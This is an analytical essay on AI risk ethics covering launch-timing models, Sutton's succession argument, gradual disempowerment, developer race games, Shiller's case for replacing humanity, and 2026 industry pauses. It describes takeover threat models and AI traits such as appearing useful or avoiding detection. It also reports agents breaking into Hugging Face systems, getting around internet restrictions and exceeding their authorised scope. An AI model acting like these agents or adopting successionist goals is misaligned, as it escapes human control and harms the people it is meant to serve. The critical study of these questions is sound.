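Suppose AI makes income grow by 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction. Running it for another year is worthwhile as long as people value a year of life at less than ten times their yearly consumption (10% divided by 1%). Suppose they currently value it at six times. As they get richer, extra consumption matters less to them relative to survival, so the value of a year of life eventually reaches ten times yearly consumption and the planner turns the AI off.

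How long the planner runs the AI depends on γ, which measures how quickly the benefit of extra consumption declines. If γ is 1, the planner runs it for 40 years, during which income grows 55-fold and the total risk of extinction is 33%. If γ is 2, the planner stops after four and a half years, when income has grown by 57% and the total risk is about 4%.

Jones also finds that people should tolerate much more risk if AI reduces mortality as well as raising incomes, which explains much of the difference between his results and Bostrom's. A person who is already rich gains little from more consumption, but a longer life gives them more years to enjoy it. Bostrom's risk thresholds would fall to the level that growth alone can justify only if people valued extra years much less than he assumes.

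Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, adds the option of pausing AI. After an error in the code was corrected in August 2025, pausing was best in some further cases.

### What life-years leave out

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected that people care about more than the length and quality of their lives. They want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and they may want to live in a world they understand. He thought the surgery analogy was misleading because in it a utilitarian planner schedules the operation without considering the patient's preferences.

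Bostrom replied that he does not think the person-affecting view is correct on its own, but that it may be part of a more plausible view and so is worth working out. He expects people's concerns for their families to roughly cancel out, since parents might accept a delay for their children's sake, while children might want to hurry for their parents' sake. He thought AI could help people understand the world better than they do now. He said the desire for the world not to end belonged in a separate analysis of extinction risk.

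That last reply is the least convincing, because people alive today want humanity to continue, and a view that counts only their interests could include that one. Even a modest concern for the future changes the results a lot. One reader rebuilt Bostrom's model and assumed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. With an initial risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the best wait before launch rises from eight months to 11 years. People would then expect to live for another 1,008 years instead of 1,120, and the risk at launch would be about 6% instead of 19%.

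Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, where Bostrom posted the paper, argued that Bostrom's conclusion follows directly from his premises. If only the present generation counts, and only AI can make it nearly immortal, then it should gamble almost everything on AI. Earlier generations could have used the same reasoning to risk everything on a tiny chance of immortality, and Habryka thinks humanity would probably have gone extinct long ago if they had.

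Bostrom's formula does have this implication. Suppose an earlier generation with 30 years left to live had been offered an elixir with a 5% chance of giving everyone 1,400 more years and a 95% chance of killing them all. Their life expectancy would have risen from 30 to 70 years, so by the simple model they should have taken it. The model would have given no weight to anyone born since, including everyone now reading Bostrom's paper. Bostrom could say that superintelligence is the first real opportunity of this kind. That would explain why the argument did no harm in the past, but it isn't a reason to ignore future people now.

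Bostrom answered that the paper's title makes clear that it focuses on existing people. He also said that governments usually act on even narrower concerns, since voters give little weight to people in future millennia or in other countries. Habryka replied that caring less about future people is very different from not caring about extinction. Governments plan decades ahead for climate change and centuries ahead for nuclear waste. He thought almost any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile, even if those already alive lived happy lives.

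Habryka also complained that Bostrom often drops the "if" from his conclusions. Bostrom states without qualification in the paper that surgery is the appropriate analogy. In the PDF, he calls it "clear" that people will live longer on average if superintelligence arrives reasonably soon, but in the forum version he calls this only "plausible".

### How much people care about extinction

Both sides of this argument appeal to what people care about. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) surveyed 2,507 people from the British public, the American public and British universities. They adapted Parfit's comparison, changing the share of humanity killed in the lesser catastrophe from 99% to 80%. Participants said which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and the lesser catastrophe or the one between the lesser catastrophe and extinction. Those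 who chose the second found extinction "uniquely bad".

In a study by Schubert and his colleagues, participants thought humanity should prevent its own extinction, but most did not find it uniquely bad. More of them found extinction uniquely bad when the victims were an animal species, when it involved less direct harm, or when the researchers asked them to consider the long-term consequences. The researchers conclude that people tend to focus on the immediate deaths. Participants generally found extinction uniquely bad if it meant losing a very good future.

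A defender of Bostrom's approach cited this study as evidence that people care mainly about those now alive. The study does support the claim that most people don't share Parfit's priorities when they first consider the question. But people can judge that the first 80% of deaths matter more than everything lost afterwards and still care a good deal about what is lost afterwards. Bostrom's scenario also resembles the condition in which people judged extinction most severely, because a failed launch would destroy the future that a successful one was supposed to bring.

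A newer study, *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (2026), asked participants directly about extinction within the next 100 years. In two American samples and one Chinese sample, 66–70% said it would be bad, 7–9% said it would be good, and the rest said neither. Perhaps a quarter of people are therefore close to the indifference Bostrom's model assumes, though some of them may have been thinking of a peaceful end. Neither study asked how much of their own life expectancy people would give up to prevent extinction, and correcting the model would require that information.

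### Consent

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thinks people's preferences should also determine who decides. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising bridge with a family in the back seat. The jump would save five minutes and carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sensible passenger would refuse. The example shows that the driver needs the passengers' permission. It is little help in judging how much risk superintelligence is worth, because five minutes is a trivial gain compared with 1,400 years.

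In *Full speed ahead!*, a reply to Bostrom's paper, Häggström argues that developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence. He accepts that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban. He calls it "shockingly elitist" that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. He also objects that Bostrom can disown the paper's reckless implications by saying he was only exploring one moral view, while policymakers may take those implications literally.

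Part of Bostrom's answer to Kulveit applies here too. He says people can study the consequences of a choice without settling who should make it, just as a patient who makes the final decision about surgery can still use an analysis of the risks. He expects the real decision to come from processes that are neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate. His answer is a fair defence of doing the calculation. But surgery is usually acceptable because the person who takes the risk has agreed to it, and the analogy doesn't show that anyone may take such a risk on behalf of eight billion others.

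Bostrom recognises that those people would also disagree about the timing. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose, so they should generally prefer an earlier launch than the young and comfortable. He therefore thinks that giving extra weight to the worst off would shorten the optimal wait before launch. The opposite would follow if life beyond about 70 added little value, since the old would then have little to gain and the young would have most to lose. Bostrom rejects that idea, citing a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health.

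Bostrom's average can therefore differ from what most people would choose for themselves. In his model, if launching carries a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, with no discounting and no change in the quality of life, an immediate launch benefits only people whose own chance of dying is above about 2.7% a year. In rich countries, they are usually in their mid-seventies or older. A healthy 20-year-old already has the low death rate that superintelligence is supposed to provide, and loses almost nothing by waiting. If everyone voted purely to maximise their own life expectancy, a proposal to launch immediately would lose heavily. It could win if people expected life afterwards to be about ten times as good and were impatient for it to begin.

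## Sutton's argument that succession by machines cannot be stopped

A vote on when to launch superintelligence would matter only if someone could enforce the result. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), doubts that anyone could. In Dwarkesh Patel's 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, he called succession "to digital intelligence or augmented humans" inevitable and gave a four-step argument:

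1. No government or organisation represents all of humanity, and people do not agree on how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level, and will go on to reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings around will gain resources and power.

Patel accepted all four steps, but a conclusion that depends on all of them is less certain than any one. If each step has a 90% chance of being true given the steps before it, the conclusion has a 66% chance. That is a good reason to worry about succession, but it is far from inevitable.

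The idea is much older than the interview. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, predicted in his book *Mind Children* (1988) that intelligent machines would take over from humans. He admitted that they would threaten human existence by competing for the same place in the world, but he thought people had little choice but to build them, because societies that automated would grow richer and outlast those that did not. This prospect did not trouble him much. In a passage quoted in Jan Kulveit's essay *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), Moravec calls future machines "our progeny" and "ourselves in more potent form". The Social Science Research Council's *The AI Apocalypse* compares stories like Moravec's to religious prophecies of upheaval followed by paradise.

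### The first three steps

The first step is true today, but people can hold back one technology without agreeing on how to run the world. States with very different governments have all refrained from cloning humans. As long as building the most advanced AI requires enormous data centres, only the few organisations that own them would have to hold back. Without a world authority, nobody can guarantee restraint, but Sutton needs the stronger claim that restraint will eventually fail.

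Sutton also does not want such an authority. *The future of AI*, the abstract of one of his talks, recommends decentralised cooperation and warns against central control based on fear. He told Patel that change should be voluntary rather than imposed. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that succession is inevitable, because if most people would refuse to be succeeded, succession is either involuntary or not inevitable.

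Sutton gives no date for the second step. He thinks today's language models are a dead end because they imitate people instead of learning from experience, so even by his own account the step might be far off. Superintelligence also may not require it. Dan Hendrycks writes in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that AI researchers used to talk about "designing" AIs and now talk about "steering" them, because the systems largely teach themselves. Sutton welcomes machine minds partly because he expects them to be designed, meaning that their makers will understand them and be able to change them at will. If superintelligence arrives before that understanding, humanity could be succeeded by something that nobody designed in this sense.

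As for the third step, there is no obvious reason for progress to stop at the human level. AlphaGo beat the best human players of the board game Go, and AlphaZero then surpassed AlphaGo without studying any human games. Hendrycks adds that computer chips operate at least a million times faster than neurons. At that speed, a machine otherwise equal to a human could do 11 days of thinking in a second.

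These facts suggest that superintelligence is possible, but whether people will stop before they reach it depends on their choices, which are the subject of the first step in Sutton's argument. Models of AI progress can easily leave those choices out. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, discusses a model in which AI improves itself until it reaches a technological singularity. The researchers who built the model assumed that only limited resources would interrupt this process.

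### Whether power goes to the most intelligent

Sutton discussed his views with Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google at a 2023 conference. As Mohammad Rashidujjaman Rifat reports in *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Agüera y Arcas said there were "virtually zero instances" in history of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. Sutton agreed and said he was looking for approaches that avoid dominance.

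But the fourth step is about power, which the less intelligent can lose without being exterminated. Gorillas are still alive, but Hendrycks points out that their survival now depends entirely on humans. If people ended up in the same position, that would count as replacement.

Among humans, intelligence is a poor guide to who holds power. The cleverest people rarely run countries, and a business owner can employ people cleverer than herself without losing the business, because courts and police protect her ownership. These examples may have little bearing on machines, since even the cleverest employee is only slightly more capable than the owner and has to obey the same courts. But they show that intelligence does not automatically bring power, so the fourth step needs an explanation of how machines would escape the arrangements that stop clever employees from taking over the business.

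Hendrycks attributes this to natural selection, which operates wherever individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. Biologists call these the Lewontin conditions, and they don't require genes. AIs vary because companies, armies and private users want different things from them. Later AIs resemble earlier ones because developers copy and modify existing models, and even a model trained from scratch reuses old designs and data. Some AIs spread faster than others because people adopt the ones that work best.

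Some of the traits that help an AI spread are harmful. People will buy a useful AI, but they will also buy one that only appears useful. An AI is more likely to survive if its owner can't easily do without it. An AI told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it, and will sometimes do better. Hendrycks calls such traits selfish, meaning only that they help an AI spread at the expense of others, whether or not it intends anything.

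Weakly constrained AIs can come to outnumber the rest with only a small advantage, if it lasts. Suppose they start as 1% of AIs and spread 10% faster than the rest in each generation. The ratio of weakly to strongly constrained AIs starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.1 each generation, so the two groups are equal in size after about 48 generations. That would take 12 years if developers replaced their models every three months, but only two days if AIs redesigned themselves every hour.

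By the same arithmetic, lawbreaking AIs would become rarer if customers, courts and insurers made them spread 10% more slowly than other AIs. Cattle also meet the Lewontin conditions, and farmers have bred them to be docile for thousands of years. So selection will happen when the conditions are met, but the traits it favours depend on who or what does the selecting.

Hendrycks doubts that people will keep control of AI. Competition pushes companies to hand more decisions to AIs and check them less, and companies that refuse lose business. He thinks competition has already made AI less safe. Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed rules that people could inspect, whereas its successors are more capable and much harder to understand. But he does not think the outcome is inevitable. He says unprecedented global coordination could thwart natural selection, and he proposes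 limits on what AIs may do and institutions that encourage cooperation.

### Disempowerment without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how humans could lose power even if no AI tried to take it. It argues that economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy. A less visible and perhaps more important reason is that these institutions need people. About 60% of American national income pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd.

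If AI can do all this work better and more cheaply, institutions will no longer need people. Wages will fall, and consumers will lose influence along with their income. A government that lives on taxes from AI companies and keeps order with machines will have less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to states that live on oil revenue, which tend to be less responsive to their people. Firms and governments that keep humans in charge will fall behind those that don't. Laws could protect human workers, but companies that profit from automation can use their growing wealth to influence them.

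People might not notice the loss at first, because they could be getting richer. Suppose humans control 90% of the economy and AIs control 10%, and that the human part grows by 3% a year and the AI part by 20%. After about 14 years, people are 50% richer but control only half of the economy, and their share keeps falling. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It becomes absolute if AIs then outbid people for land and energy and many can no longer afford what they need to live.

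This mechanism supports Sutton's fourth step better than a comparison of intelligence does, because it explains why the usual protections would fail. It also doesn't depend on the AIs having bad goals, since people as a whole could lose control even if each AI did exactly what its owner wanted.

The comparison with oil states is less decisive. Norway found oil after it had become a stable democracy, and it has remained one. People who still have votes and property when automation begins could use them to secure a share of the proceeds. Kulveit and colleagues expect voting to continue but to matter less, as politicians rely on AI for advice and to draft and implement laws. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. This doesn't show that nobody could devise one, and they make some proposals themselves.

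Jedlička objects that their scenario contains only feedback that makes matters worse. In his view, it shows a society heading for catastrophe with no serious opposition, which rarely happens in history. People who expect to lose their jobs or their say in government organise against it, and some resist a technology simply because others are pushing it on them. Countries also adopt technologies at different speeds. Jedlička therefore thinks that the expectation of superintelligence could cause an upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity", before superintelligence arrives.

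Jedlička is probably right that people will resist, but they could still fail. In the future that *Gradual Disempowerment* describes, AI helps governments predict and prevent unrest, so resistance works best early, while employers still need workers and governments still need soldiers. If the upheaval Jedlička predicts comes before those needs disappear, people might be able to change the outcome.

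### Whether replacement follows, and whether it would be good

Only the fourth step leads from building superintelligence to replacing humanity, and even that step may not show that humanity would be replaced. Sutton's conclusion covers "augmented humans" as well as machines. If people enhanced by technology ended up in charge, unenhanced people might lose power, but it would be odd to say that machines had replaced humanity.

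Sutton also told Patel that succession could turn out well or badly. If so, people can still influence a great deal even if succession is certain.

None of this shows that replacement would be good. According to the abstract of Sutton's talk, if AI is the inevitable next step in the development of the universe, it should be "embraced with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". But people can expect something and still dread it, as most do with their own deaths. Hendrycks criticises Sutton and others in the field for treating whatever evolution produces as progress. The blog post *Water Above the Ocean* argues that technology largely determines how societies develop, and treats this as a reason to worry about AI, because citizens would have to trust in the kindness of their rulers if governments no longer needed their labour.

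In the interview, Sutton also gave reasons to welcome succession. He thinks humanity has a poor record, and that people could choose to see intelligent machines as their offspring and take pride in them. Patel replied that kinship isn't enough, since the Nazis were human and nobody would happily hand power to a future generation of them. Replacement could be inevitable without being good, so an argument that it would be good, such as the philosopher Derek Shiller's, needs reasons like Sutton's.

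### Technologies that people have held back

The strongest case for inevitability comes from the founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all human work. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone chooses. They compare humanity to a stream flowing into a valley, which will reach the valley floor even if people put barriers in its way.

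Their main evidence is that people often invent the same thing independently. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France discovered the modern way of smelting aluminium in 1886. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Societies that had no contact also developed similar technologies. When the Spanish reached the Aztecs in 1519, they found irrigation, cities laid out in grids, professional armies and the number zero.

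This is good evidence that no single inventor can prevent an invention by abandoning it. It is much weaker evidence about what happens when nearly everyone tries to prevent one, since nobody was trying to stop the telephone. The historical record is also less uniform than Barnett and colleagues suggest. In his reply, *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago, co-founder of the AI company Workshop Labs, points out that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but never used them for transport. Builders went nearly two thousand years without the recipe for Roman concrete.

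Barnett and colleagues accept that people have stopped human cloning and nearly ended nuclear power in the United States. They attribute the decline of nuclear power to substitutes such as coal and gas. They say cloning would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage, and has been feasible for only about one generation. They conclude that efforts to prevent a technology fail when it offers a quick and overwhelming advantage, as nuclear weapons did. They also cite the American attempt to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s, which collapsed within five years as the software spread over the internet.

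Drago calls this unfalsifiable, because whenever people hold a technology back, Mechanize can say that the technology's advantages were not decisive. But one can often judge those advantages without waiting to see whether people adopt the technology. People knew in 1945 that nuclear weapons were decisive, so the claim can be tested against them.

The result of that test is mixed. Several countries built nuclear weapons despite efforts to stop them. But President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, and only nine have them today. Many others have the money and skill to build them, and South Africa built six and then dismantled them. Treaties, inspections and the protection of allies persuaded most countries to forgo a weapon that offered an enormous advantage. Agreements without inspections can fail, as when the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning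 biological weapons and secretly expanded its programme.

Advanced AI resembles nuclear weapons in that training the largest models takes huge data centres, which are hard to hide, but it resembles encryption in that anyone who obtains a finished model can copy it. An agreement would therefore have to take effect before such a model spread, and falling training costs would make it harder to enforce.

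The founders of Mechanize also concede that delay may be possible. In Damon Binder's model of when to launch, waiting several decades can raise the chance of success from 80% to 94%. Even if succession by machines cannot be stopped, a 46-year delay is therefore worthwhile if people use the time to prepare.

### "Someone else will build it"

Barnett and colleagues argue that developers can only speed up full automation or wait for others to start it. Many people who work on AI reason similarly about superintelligence. If others will build it anyway, a developer who stops seems to achieve nothing.

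That would follow only if others were certain to build it, and just as soon and as safely. Suppose a catastrophe would kill eight billion people, and one developer's stopping reduces its chance by only one percentage point. That would still save 80 million lives on average. The developer's staff may also be hard to replace. Drago notes that Meta reportedly offered a single AI researcher more than a billion dollars, which would make little sense if others could easily do the same work. He adds that a company shouldn't need to recruit people to bring about something inevitable. That criticism is weaker, because the founders of Mechanize claim their work will bring automation sooner, which they think is desirable.

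Stopping can still be a mistake if it only lets someone more reckless take the lead. Whether it is depends on what the others will do, as a simple game between two developers illustrates. Each can race to build superintelligence or hold back until it is safer. A race that avoids catastrophe is worth 100 to the winner and 20 to the loser, and a catastrophe is worth 0 to both. If both hold back, they later share a safer system worth 60 to each. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. Let d be the chance that racing ends in catastrophe. Then a developer who races alone can expect 100(1 − d), one who holds back alone can expect 20(1 − d), and each can expect 60(1 − d) if both race.

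| What happens | Value to this developer if d = 20% | Value to this developer if d = 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 60 | 60 |
| It races and the other holds back | 80 | 50 |
| It holds back and the other races | 16 | 10 |
| Both race | 48 | 30 |

At a 20% risk, each developer does better by racing, getting 80 instead of 60 if the other holds back and 48 instead of 16 if the other races. Both therefore race and get 48, although both would get 60 if they held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which is what people usually have in mind when they call a race unstoppable.

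At a 50% risk, a developer whose rival holds back does best to hold back too, because restraint is then worth 60 and racing 50. Mutual restraint is therefore stable. Mutual racing is also stable, because a developer whose rival races does better to race. Holding back is worth more only if the developer is at least two-thirds confident that the rival will do the same.

Below a risk of 40%, mutual restraint needs outside help, such as a penalty for racing alone. At a 20% risk, any such penalty above 20 would make mutual restraint stable. Above 40%, the developers mainly need to be able to check on each other. Mutual restraint is harder with more rivals. If a developer has four rivals and each has a 90% chance of holding back, the chance that all four do is 66%.

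Disagreement about the risk is also dangerous. If one developer believes the risk is 20% and the other believes it is 50%, the first will race, and the second is then better off racing too. "Someone else will build it" is therefore sometimes true, but it may be true merely because enough developers believe it. Jedlička compares such a belief to a bank run, in which customers who expect a sound bank to fail withdraw their money and so make it fail.

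The game leaves out a lot about real developers. They interact repeatedly, so they can start with short pauses and extend them if others reciprocate. They can also be wrong about who is ahead.

### The pauses of 2026

This argument had its first serious test in 2026. In February, the AI company Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The game predicts this choice for a developer that expects its rivals to race.

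Then AI agents began to cause real damage. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's own account, *Path to Astra*, the company paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold until 28 August. Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, after another of its agents got around internet restrictions, OpenAI said it would pause all other training and tool use for its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

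On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic unilaterally committed to the outside evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns.

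President Trump refused to slow AI development, saying the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and on 29 September he vowed never to "stifle" AI. That day, he and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. The United States and China had agreed a few days earlier to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. Google announced its new flagship model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September, with restricted access at first.

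These events count against the claim that competition makes any pause impossible. Companies with billions of dollars at stake stopped work they wanted to continue, without a world government forcing them to. In the game's terms, the incidents probably raised the companies' estimates of d, and Altman's promise is the kind of matching step that could build trust.

The pauses are much weaker evidence against Sutton, who said only that succession would come eventually. Most lasted weeks, and each company was mainly dealing with faults in its own systems. Shelving a release also doesn't stop a company from using the model internally or building the next one. Holding back for decades would take an agreement that also bound the companies and governments least worried about the risk, which in the autumn of 2026 included the American government.

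### Why the belief appeals to people

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Kulveit offers a psychological explanation for the spread of successionism, the view that replacement by AI is desirable, or that it is inevitable and should be welcomed. He treats ideas as competing to spread from mind to mind, and argues that an idea can succeed by relieving distress. People who build AI know the arguments that it could be catastrophic, but want to see themselves as good. The thought of becoming obsolete is sad, and extinction is frightening. People also like to be on the winning side of history, and have learned to associate technology with progress.

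Successionism removes all of this discomfort. If machines are humanity's rightful heirs, the people who build them are heroes, and if the machines' rise is inevitable, nobody is to blame for it. Kulveit says nearly all genocidal ideologies have involved a claim to know where history was going. He includes the Mechanize founders' argument among the narratives of inevitability that successionists can draw on.

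But explaining why people hold a belief does not show that it is false, since a person can find a belief comforting and also have good reasons for it. Someone could explain fear of AI in a similar way, since it may be exciting to know a terrible secret that others ignore. Kulveit says that his essay mostly sets aside whether successionism is true. He thinks it is false and dangerous, and gives separate reasons in an appendix, including that most people want their children to inherit the future.

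If Kulveit is right that AI developers would find succession comforting whether or not it was inevitable, then the fact that many of them believe it is inevitable is poor evidence that it is. He expects the distress that this belief relieves to be strongest among those closest to AI development, and to grow as human-level AI approaches. A survey could test this by comparing developers with equally well-informed people outside the industry, but he does not cite one. Even a clear result would affect only how far to trust developers' opinions, not Sutton's argument, because Sutton has stated his reasons and anyone can check them.

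## Shiller's argument for replacing humanity on purpose

Sutton asks people to welcome their successors because he thinks nobody can prevent succession. The philosopher Derek Shiller argues that people should deliberately replace humanity, even if they could easily prevent its replacement (*In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, 2017). He thinks human lives are much worse than lives could be. If engineers learn to make artificial creatures whose lives are far better, he argues, "the good and decent thing" would be for humanity to die out and leave its resources to them. In the inequality for deciding whether to build superintelligence, this puts R, the value of replacement, above H, the value of a continued human future.

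### The argument step by step

1. People will be able to make artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every way that matters morally, including consciousness.
2. They will be able to leave out the flaws that make human lives worse, so artificial lives could be much better than human ones.
3. Resources are finite, and the land, energy and effort that keep humans alive could support better artificial lives instead.
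4. When people can greatly improve the well-being of future generations at a comparatively low cost to themselves, they should do so, even if this changes who those generations are.
5. Humanity could die out gradually and in comfort, so the cost to people now alive would be low.
6. Therefore, once such creatures are possible, people should engineer the extinction of the human race and devote its resources to them.

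Shiller traces the flaws in human lives to evolution, which favoured traits that helped our ancestors survive, whether or not those traits made anyone happy. People age, fall ill and die. They want things they cannot have, act against their own interests, and are cruel to one another. The designers of humanity's replacements would have no reason to copy these flaws.

Shiller defends the fourth step, which he calls the Future Beneficence Principle, by comparing it to a principle most people already accept, that it would be wrong to enrich ourselves by doing far greater harm to future generations. Heating the planet, for example, seems wrong even though a different climate policy would have changed who met whom and when they had children, so that the people who suffer would never have been born. If we must not make the future much worse for our own small benefit, he asks, why shouldn't we make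 a small sacrifice to make it much better?

One possible answer to Shiller is that doing harm is worse than failing to help, but he doubts that distinction in general. Another is that we must not lower anyone's well-being but need not raise it. He replies that choices about the distant future rarely raise or lower any particular person's well-being, because they change which people will exist. He adds that nearly every policy with distant effects does some good and some harm, so if the good counted for nothing, people would be allowed to do almost nothing.

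Shiller's conclusion resembles the philosopher Julian Savulescu's principle that parents should select, from the children they could have, the one they expect to have the best life. Shiller extends the choice to artificial children, and thinks that what they are made of is morally irrelevant.

Shiller also limits his conclusion. He does not justify forcing anyone, asks nobody to commit suicide, and would let anyone who wanted natural children have them. He leaves open whether replacement would be a duty or only admirable. He allows that readers may treat the argument as a *reductio* (a proof that an assumption is false because it leads to an unacceptable conclusion), but then they have to say which assumption they reject.

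### His answers to three objections

Some people think that imperfections give human lives their depth, since a life without obstacles might be happy but pointless. Shiller agrees that obstacles can be good, but argues that it would be a remarkable coincidence if evolution had given us exactly the right amount of misery. Nobody teaches children to mismanage money so that they will value solvency more later. If some flaws do improve a life, designers could include them, even making creatures that search for love and usually fail because of their own insecurities.

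People might instead use medicine and genetics to perfect themselves. Shiller expects this to be harder than starting afresh, because the human body did not evolve to be easy to repair, and changing one trait may cause trouble elsewhere. Even perfected humans would need food and space, and creatures that did not run on organic matter might need far less of both.

A third objection is that humans add to the diversity of the world, as gorillas and blue whales do. Shiller answers that humans are all rather alike, so the same resources could support a much greater variety of artificial beings. He also points out that humanity has destroyed much natural diversity, and he doubts that it is fair to create beings with worse lives just to add variety. He adds that if humans must survive for diversity's sake, a token number in small communities would be enough.

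That last concession changes the conclusion, because if a few human communities remain alongside a large artificial population, humanity has shrunk but is not extinct.

### Whether anyone would benefit

On a strict person-affecting view, never making the artificial creatures would harm nobody, because the creatures would never exist. Replacement would only burden people alive now. Shiller says the view that we owe little to future generations is extreme and has few adherents.

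But someone can reject the Future Beneficence Principle without going that far. Suppose we owe everyone we bring into existence a decent life and nothing more. A policy that leaves people in 2200 to starve would then wrong them, even if they would not otherwise have been born. A human child with a good but imperfect life would have no complaint, and neither would the superb artificial being that nobody made. Someone who holds this view can condemn reckless pollution and still decline to replace humanity. But they can't explain what would be wrong with a policy that made everyone in 2200 much worse off than they might have been, if their lives were still just decent enough.

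A distinction from the philosopher Jeff McMahan also answers Shiller's point about mixed policies. The good things in a future life might give us a reason to create that life, or they might only cancel out the bad things in it. If they only cancel out the bad things, people can still approve of a policy whose benefits outweigh its harms, but the prospect of bliss gives them no reason to create anyone.

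On an impersonal view, the argument is much stronger, because the well-being of the artificial beings counts as much as anyone else's. But on that view, steps three to six would also recommend persuading one group of people to have no children if a group with happier temperaments would take their place. Most people would find that repugnant, even though everyone involved is human. An opponent of replacement can therefore object to treating any population as a container for well-being, without claiming that humans matter more than machines.

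### Whether the cost would be small

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler gave reasons to think the harm would be great in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013). He imagines that you will live to a normal age, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after you die. Although the asteroid would not shorten your life, he expects most people would be deeply distressed and would see little point in much of what they do. Someone looking for a cure for cancer would probably give up if it would take fifty years to find. He thinks the effect might extend even to pleasures that do not seem to depend on the future, such as music.

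The asteroid would also kill people you love, which might explain the distress. So Scheffler considers a second case, from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which everyone has become infertile but nobody dies early. He expects similar despair, and concludes that the lives of future strangers matter more to us in some ways than our own survival does, because so many of our activities would lose their point without them.

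This second case resembles Shiller's proposal, except that his last generation would choose to be infertile and would have artificial companions. He sees no reason why that generation should feel lonely or hopeless. John Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, goes further and uses Scheffler's idea to argue for creating them. If our lives get part of their meaning from human-like lives that continue after we die, artificial offspring could supply that meaning.

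Whether they could depends on what a person was working for. A mathematician might be glad that machines will take up her unfinished proofs. The cancer researcher would be no better off, because beings that don't get cancer have no use for a cure. Someone who wants to hand on a language, a religion or a family farm would need successors who wanted to inherit it. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt doubted that the loss would be so general, since music and friendship would still be worth having, in a comment published with Scheffler's lectures. Both Scheffler and Frankfurt were guessing how people would react.

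Even a large loss could be outweighed. If eight billion people lost a quarter of their well-being for 40 years, the loss would equal 80 billion years of ordinary human life. If eight billion artificial beings then replaced them and had lives 50 percent better than ordinary human lives, the gain would equal four billion years of ordinary human life annually, and the total gain would overtake the loss after 20 years. The objection therefore does not defeat an impersonal version of the argument, though it does defeat Shiller's own version if "comparatively low cost" means a loss that people can bear in relative comfort. If the phrase means only that the loss is smaller than the benefit, the principle requires almost unlimited sacrifice and is no longer one that most people already accept.

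A slower decline, in which people had too few children to replace themselves, would be easier to bear, because it would take centuries and most adults in every generation could still raise a family. But a voluntary decline might never end in extinction, because a minority that kept having large families could eventually outnumber everyone else. Shiller defends the right to have natural children, so he would have to allow this.

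### Why humans and machines might not coexist

The claim that resources are finite does not by itself show that humans have to disappear. Suppose a given amount of land and energy supports ten times as much well-being when machines use it. Giving everything to machines would yield 1,000 units of well-being, where humanity alone would yield 100. If humans kept 1% of the resources, the total would be 991. However efficient the machines became, letting humans keep that 1% could never reduce the total by more than a hundredth. Machines able to live in space could leave the entire planet to humans and give up even less, since the Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light.

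It is also unclear whether artificial people would take little energy to run. A human brain uses about 20 watts and a whole body about 100, although humanity uses about 2,400 watts per person once heating, transport and industry are included. An Nvidia H100, a chip common in AI data centres, draws up to 700 watts. Nobody knows how many chips an artificial person would need, or how far efficiency will improve.

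Émile Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, considers coexistence implausible for a different reason. Once superior beings ran the world, ordinary humans would be economically and politically useless but would still consume resources that the new beings could use for their own purposes. Torres sees little reason why they would keep us. Torres opposes replacement and concludes that people should not create such beings.

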